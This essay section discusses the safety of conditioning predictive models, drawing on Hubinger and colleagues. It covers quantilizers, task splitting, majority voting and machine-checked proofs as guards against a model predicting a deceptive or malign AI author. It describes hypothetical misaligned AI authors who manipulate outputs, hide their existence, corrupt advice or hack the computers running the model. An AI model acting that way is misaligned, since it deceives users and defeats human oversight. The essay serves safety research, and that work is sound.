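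But people may divide up a problem in ways that suit a language model badly, which Hubinger and colleagues consider a serious obstacle to competing with less restricted systems. The user could describe someone whose strengths and weaknesses resemble the model's, but such a person would sound suspiciously like an AI. The user could instead describe a researcher whose task is to divide the problem into steps that suit an AI. This keeps the author human, but placing AI in the author's world carries its own risk.

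### A predicted human will claim to be human

If a user asks a predicted human researcher whether it is an AI, the correct prediction is "no", because a human would say no. An accurate prediction therefore gives the user a false answer. Hubinger and colleagues note that this could badly confuse people, and that the proposed EU AI Act would have restricted AI systems from passing as human without disclosing that they are AI.

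They suggest predicting a human who is pretending to be an AI, or having a second model rewrite the answers to correctly describe their source. The pretence might make the predicted human more likely to realise what is happening. Both methods also require unusual prompts, which could lead the model to predict an unsafe AI. And if the model were an agent with goals instead of a predictor, training it to claim to be human would teach it to lie.

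The problem is smaller for research papers than for chatbots, since readers don't usually ask whether a paper's author is human. But the paper would carry the name of a real person who didn't write it. If users published such papers without correcting the byline, later training data would contain AI writing under human names, and naming a human author would give less protection. In the example, if AI wrote 10% of the texts under the researcher's name instead of 1%, the chance that a text scoring above 4 had an AI author would rise from 7% to 45%.

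## Asking for less and splitting the task

Naming a human author works only if that author could plausibly fulfil the request. Filters and tags have the same weakness, because an AI is the most likely author of any text that no human could write. The simplest remedy is to ask only for text that a human could plausibly write.

### How much a user can ask for

The strictest version of this remedy treats as unsafe any request for text beyond what a human would be likely to write. Hubinger and colleagues consider this version but hope that careful conditioning can extend the safe range to "max human". They define this as the best that any group of highly capable people could achieve without AI help, under perfect conditions and in a reasonable time, such as five years.

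Max human is a limit on ability, so a request can be within it and still be very improbable. Five hundred excellent mathematicians with five free years and no rivalries might solve a problem that they would never solve in their ordinary jobs. But if the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 10,000 to such a project and a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 to a hidden manipulator, a prompt that describes the project's results carries a 91% risk of manipulation. For this reason, a user will often have to ask for much less than max human.

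The model's ability sets another limit. Hubinger and colleagues recommend staying on the "capability elicitation frontier", which means asking for the best work the model can do, but no better. To find it, the user goes through requests in order of decreasing probability, measures the quality of the results, and stops when the quality stops improving. If the results improve as the required score rises from 1 to 3 but are no better at 4, the user should go back to 3, since asking for more only makes an AI author more likely.

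With this procedure, the user discovers that quality has levelled off only after going one step too far, and has to look at the output to measure its quality. Quality may also keep improving because the model has switched to predicting a more capable AI. The procedure finds the limit of the model's ability, so it protects the user only while that limit is below the point where human authors become implausible.

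### Choosing the best of many ordinary texts

A user can generate many ordinary texts and choose among the best instead of asking for an extraordinary one. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a formal version of this idea, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution, such as the texts that careful researchers would write. It ranks the texts by how good they seem, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

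The texts it keeps had a total probability of *q*, so the probability of each one grows by a factor of 1/*q*. If D(*a*) is the probability of text *a* in the trusted distribution and Q(*a*) is its probability under the quantilizer, then

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*) / *q*.

The same limit applies to all the malign texts together. Suppose one text in a million is malign and *q* is 0.001. Out of a billion texts, 1,000 are malign. In the worst case, all of them seem good enough to rank in the top million, so the chance of picking one is one in a thousand. If malign texts seem no better than others, the chance stays at one in a million.

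A user can approximate this by generating 1,000 texts and choosing the best. The chance that the batch contains any malign text is at most one in a thousand, so the chance of choosing a malign one is no higher.

The table shows what the user gains if the quality scores follow the earlier bell curve for human texts, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Average score | Highest possible risk |
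|---|---|---|
| 1 (no selection) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 4.95 | no guarantee |

Each tenfold increase in selectivity raises the worst-case risk tenfold but improves the quality by less than the one before.

A prompt that requires a high score has much the same effect, since it also restricts the predictor to the top part of its distribution. Such selection is safe only if AI wrote very few of the texts in the starting distribution. About one human text in 741 scores above 3, so if AI wrote 0.01% of the texts, the quantilizer limit on the probability of an AI author is about 7%. The actual probability in the example is 0.05%. If AI wrote 24% of the texts, the limit is above 100% and provides no guarantee.

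In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) explains that the guarantee applies when the ranking can overrate a text by any amount but underrate one only to a limited extent. Under that assumption, no other strategy has a better worst case than quantilization. If the ranking can be wrong by any amount in either direction, only plain imitation of the trusted distribution has a guarantee.

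Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated control tasks with flawed scores. In a pinball game, for example, a player can trap the ball between two bumpers and keep scoring indefinitely. In all three tasks, quantilizers did better than systems that maximised the flawed score, but they clearly beat imitation of the human players in only one and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two.

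A user samples from a predictor's estimate of human writing, which may be less safe than human writing itself. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) found a serious problem with a closely related and common method, in which developers train a model to earn rewards but penalise it for moving too far from the predictor it started as. In an unfamiliar situation, a good predictor can't rule out behaviour that the people it learned from would never show, so it gives that behaviour some probability. A system seeking reward can then exploit that behaviour and incur only a small penalty. More training data helps extremely slowly, because new kinds of situations keep arising. When the researchers trained a real language model this way, they found evidence of the effect, with results that were bad but not catastrophic.

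A quantilizer has a similar weakness. If careful humans would write a malign text once in a billion times but the predictor gives such texts a probability of one in 100,000, the risk at *q* = 0.001 could be as high as 1%. The possibility of a misaligned AI author is a good reason to expect the predictor's probability to be higher than the human rate.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a user picks the best of ten versions of each section in a six-section paper. Each choice can make a particular text ten times as likely, so the six together can make a particular paper a million times as likely. Generating whole papers and selecting once is safer.

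Hubinger and colleagues mention decision transformers as another way to control selection. These models predict the score a text will receive before they write it, so a user can fill in a score that is good but not extreme. The user can just as easily fill in a score higher than any in the training data, which makes these models more dangerous if the user is careless.

### Splitting a hard request in two

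If a task is too improbable for one request, a user can split it into smaller parts and ask for each separately. The conditioning project's September 2022 strategy post compared these options and also worked out the risk from a hidden manipulator.

Let *n* be the predictor's prior probability that there is no manipulator, and let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be the natural probabilities of the two steps. A request succeeds if the predicted world has no manipulator. As before, the calculation assumes that a manipulator could satisfy any condition. For one request that covers both steps, the probability of success is

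*n x*₁*x*₂ / (*n x*₁*x*₂ + 1 − *n*).

For two separate requests, it is

[*n x*₁ / (*n x*₁ + 1 − *n*)] × [*n x*₂ / (*n x*₂ + 1 − *n*)].

Suppose there is a 99% prior probability of no manipulator, and the task has two steps, each with a natural probability of 0.01. Asking for both steps at once has a natural probability of one in 10,000 and succeeds about 1% of the time. Asking for each step separately succeeds about 50% of the time per step, so both succeed about 25% of the time. Splitting the task is much better, but a three in four chance of manipulation is still terrible.

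If the steps have natural probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the advantage disappears, with the joint request succeeding 89.9% of the time and the separate ones 89.8%. In general, separate requests are better when *x*₁ + *x*₂ + (1 − *n*)/*n* is less than 1. Splitting helps most when both steps are hard. Separating an easy step from a hard one achieves little, because the hard step alone is almost as improbable as the whole task.

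A user might also request one hard step and try to do the other in the real world. In the example with two steps of 0.01, this works only about 0.5% of the time if the user's own chance of success is also 0.01. Splitting the task this way makes sense only if the user's step is one that people can do fairly reliably.

Splitting a task more finely helps up to a point. The table divides the same one in 10,000 task into equally difficult steps.

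| Number of separate requests | Chance that all are free of a manipulator |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 68% |
| 9 | 78% |
| 20 | 73% |
| 100 | 33% |

Beyond about nine requests, the chance falls again, since even a very ordinary request carries the 1% prior risk of a manipulator.

These figures assume that the steps are independent, so that success at one doesn't make success at the other more likely. This is often false in research. If solving the first problem gives people a 50% chance of solving the second, the natural probability of solving both is 0.005 instead of 0.0001. The joint request then succeeds 33% of the time, compared with 25% for separate requests. Splitting works best for largely unrelated problems, and a difficult research problem may not have many parts like that.

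### Why the parts have to stay separate

In much research, people need one result before they can start on the next. A user could ask for a year of research, put the result into a new prompt as if it existed today, and ask for another year. Hubinger and colleagues warn against this, because a year's research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year.

Suppose a year's progress has a natural probability of one in ten and the prior probability of a manipulator is one in a thousand. The first request then carries a risk of about 1%. If the same progress has only a one in a thousand chance of appearing overnight, a second request for another year's progress, starting from the first, has a natural probability of one in 10,000, and the risk rises to 91%. After enough rounds, the model may correctly infer that a predictor wrote the earlier research. This is still dangerous because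 the model may expect that predictor to be misaligned.

So the user has to run the requests in parallel and combine the results outside the model. This rules out most forms of factored cognition, in which many people or copies of a model each solve a small part of a problem and pass their answers to others. Training the model on the combined answers doesn't avoid the difficulty, since it puts AI text into the training data.

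Imitative amplification repeatedly trains a model to imitate a person who consults copies of the model. This makes the model more likely to predict an AI author, and it also encourages the model to predict itself. If the person answers question A by asking a copy about B, and answers B by asking about A, almost any pair of matching answers is a correct prediction, so the process doesn't favour the true answer.

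Hubinger and colleagues still think amplification might work. Having the model predict the eventual result of the training process should be no worse than carrying the process out, and might speed it up. If people always break questions into strictly smaller ones, there should in theory be only one consistent set of answers, but in practice people will not always manage this. If one version of the model predicts a malign superintelligence pretending to take part, later versions that predict the outcome will have to predict its influence too.

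The risk from reused text must also depend on how surprising the text is. Unlike a list of numbers sorted by a computer, a finished alignment theory that appears overnight needs an explanation. Feeding the results of many small routine steps back into a model should be fairly safe, unless the steps add up to something no human could have done in the same time.

### Risk over many requests

Even if each request is safe enough on its own, a user who makes many may eventually get a malign answer. Hubinger and colleagues calculate that if each run has an independent probability *p* of predicting a deceptive AI, a user can expect to encounter one after about 1/*p* runs. If *p* is one in a thousand, the chance of at least one such run is about 10% after 100 runs and 63% after 1,000.

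The runs may not be independent from the user's point of view. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to a deceptive AI existing, but the user can't see which and thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that it is 1. Then either all the runs are malign or none are, and the total risk stays at one in a thousand however many runs the user makes. Perfect correlation would also raise the success rate of the two separate requests from 25% to about 50%.

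If the predictor itself is uncertain, each run is a new draw and the risk accumulates. The strategy post points out that a manipulator could make this worse by leaving no clear evidence of its existence. The predictor would then stay uncertain, and a user who makes many requests would be more likely to get a malign answer at least once.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the same question several times and taking a majority vote. If each of five independent runs has a 10% chance of giving a malign answer, the chance that at least three do is 0.9%. But the user must be able to compare the answers, which is easy for a multiple-choice question and hard for a research paper. The method also fails if a single malign answer can do harm before the vote, for example by hacking the computers that run the model.

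### How well tasks split in practice

Experiments on splitting tasks have mostly measured accuracy and cost, and provide little evidence about which author a model predicts. They do show what kinds of work people can split.

*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) reports that splitting a question into steps helps models flag questions they can't answer but doesn't supply the missing knowledge. The main experiments used plans that people had checked. In a separate test, the open model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produced usable plans in most cases, though weaker models were less dependable. A strong predictor might therefore plan the split itself, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking for promising ways to divide up alignment research. But splitting can't help much if the research needs an idea that nobody has had.

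Many current multi-agent AI systems don't keep the agents' work separate. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares designs in which agents debate or take orders from a coordinator with one in which agents work independently and a single step combines their results. Only the independent design resembles the parallel requests that Hubinger and colleagues consider safe.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) is the most impressive example of splitting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The solution took more than a million steps, and a system that made errors on 1% of steps would be expected to fail after about 100. The researchers split the puzzle into the smallest possible steps, had the model answer each several times, and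 took a vote. They also looked for warning signs in the answers, to reduce the errors that several answers might share.

Voting can greatly reduce errors. If each answer is wrong 1% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of nine answers is wrong about once in 80 million steps, so the chance of any mistake in a million steps is about 1%. Voting doesn't help if all nine tend to make the same mistake.

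This success depends on each step having one correct answer that a model can usually find. Few steps in alignment research are like that. If a predictor expects a misaligned AI author, that author's flaws may appear in every answer, and a vote would then select an answer that has them.

Splitting easy problems can simply waste effort. *Select-Then-Decompose* (2025) compared several methods on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems:

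| Method | Accuracy | Average tokens | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 33.1% | 106 | 1 |
| Reason step by step | 93.2% | 396 | 1 |
| Plan, then solve in one response | 92.7% | 468 | 1 |
| Plan, then do each step in a separate call | 92.3% | 2,443 | 5.1 |

Reasoning step by step made a very large difference, but using separate calls took six times as many tokens without improving accuracy. These problems are short enough for a model to solve in one go, so the result is weak evidence about a five-year research project.

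The essay *when to use quantilization* argues more generally that imitating human reasoning, including through factored cognition, is safe in theory but basically gives people only faster thinking, not better thinking. This may be enough for a user who wants to stay below max human, since max human already includes what many people could do in several years.

### Asking the model how to ask

A user who doesn't know how to write a safe prompt could first ask the predictor for research on how to write one. Hubinger and colleagues think this is a better first request than a full alignment solution, because humans are more likely to make progress on safe prompting. Suppose humans have a 1 in 10 chance of producing useful research on prompting and a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a full solution. If the prior probability of a manipulator is 1 in 1,000, the risk that a manipulator wrote the text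 is about 1% for the prompting research and 91% for the full solution.

The user still needs a reason to trust the answer. If the predicted author is a misaligned AI, its advice could corrupt every later request based on it. Experts would therefore have to understand why the advice works, which is easier for a short argument about prompts than for a complete alignment theory.

The predicted researchers might also conclude that no safe method exists. A laboratory that had invested heavily in predictors would then have lost valuable time. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want people to work on the question in advance.

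### Accepting only what a computer can check

A user could accept only outputs that are safe whoever wrote them, instead of trying to control the author. Mathematical proofs come closest to this. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Nobody could read all of that carefully, but the next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

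The checks didn't depend on Claude's honesty. If a malign superintelligence had written the same 17 million lines, the theorem would be just as true. People only have to trust the checking program and confirm that the final statement in Lean is the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians have studied that hypothesis since 1859 and agree on what it means, so it would have been very hard to hide an extra assumption from them.

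A prompt for such a proof could therefore safely ask for more than max human, as long as people use the output only to learn that the theorem is true. Reading the proof for its ideas might not be safe, particularly if it comes with comments or an explanation. An author able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might also be able to find a bug in the checker, so it would be sensible to use several checkers written by different people.

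Most research has no equivalent of the short, agreed statement that a proof establishes. A claim that a training method makes AI systems honest depends on what honesty means, how well the tests measure it, and how the systems behave in situations nobody has tested. A proof could show that the method has some mathematical property, but people would still have to judge whether that property is the right one. A biologist can't prove a drug is safe without facts about human bodies.

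Software is somewhere in between. A program can pass every test and still contain a security hole, because the tests cover only the failures someone thought of. A full proof that the program meets its specification gives a stronger guarantee, but someone has to write a specification that rules out every kind of harm.

According to *Alignment is not solved*, researchers have made little progress on "hard fuzzy tasks". The essay warns that once people can no longer understand what models do, alignment work will feel like improving the score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust. The research a user most wants from a superhuman predictor consists mostly of hard fuzzy tasks, so asking only for proofs would be safe but would exclude almost all of it.

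### Whether a restricted predictor can compete

The obvious objection to asking for less is that other people will ask for more. If one laboratory limits its models to what humans could do, a rival without that limit may get better results and build more dangerous systems first.

Hubinger and colleagues concede that their approach stops working at some level of ability, but reply that it doesn't have to work forever. They hope that the first models that can transform the world will still be below max human, and that people can use those models to learn how to align the next ones. Up to that level, they expect a careful user to get nearly everything a careless user could, with a little more effort. Developers already train large predictors, and a prompt that asks for a human researcher's writing is not fundamentally different from the prompts people already write.

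Hubinger and colleagues argue that planning towards a goal need not give agents an advantage over predictors, because a predictor can predict people who plan. A predictor can also manage its own computation efficiently, since no predictor has enough to model the whole world in equal detail. It has to spend some effort on details such as which synonym an author would choose, but Hubinger and colleagues expect this effort to be small. A prompt that makes the style and format clear reduces it further.

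Events since 2023 have weakened the reply, at least in mathematics. Nobody knows whether an ideal group of mathematicians could have proved the Riemann hypothesis in five years, but real mathematicians had failed for over 150 years. If the best models are already near or above max human in some fields, careful conditioning may not match an unrestricted system there for long. It could do so for longer in alignment research, where progress depends more on judgement and experiments.

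Hubinger now supports a broader version of the plan, in which people use the best model they can trust as an automated alignment researcher. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he calls this a very good plan but gives several reasons why it can't replace human work on the hard parts of alignment. The automated researcher must be aligned, which may require solving some of the same problems. People who haven't worked on those problems won't know what to ask it for or how to judge its results. And if laboratories are racing, there may be too little time to leave the hardest work until the end.

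One careful user's restraint also doesn't stop others from using risky prompts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that trying a risky prompt costs far less than training a new model, so other teams with similar models could easily predict a malign superintelligence by accident. Even an employee at a careful laboratory could do this by asking about their future great-grandchildren out of curiosity, or about share prices in the year they plan to retire. Hubinger and colleagues therefore want the leading developers to have a plan for quickly using modest abilities to reduce the danger, for example by advancing safety research or helping laboratories coordinate.

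Some useful requests are modest enough for this approach. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking a predictor what the world will look like after someone releases a powerful new AI. If it predicts that things will go well, that is weak evidence, because a deceptive AI could make the world look good. A prediction of disaster is more believable and might persuade the developers not to release the AI.
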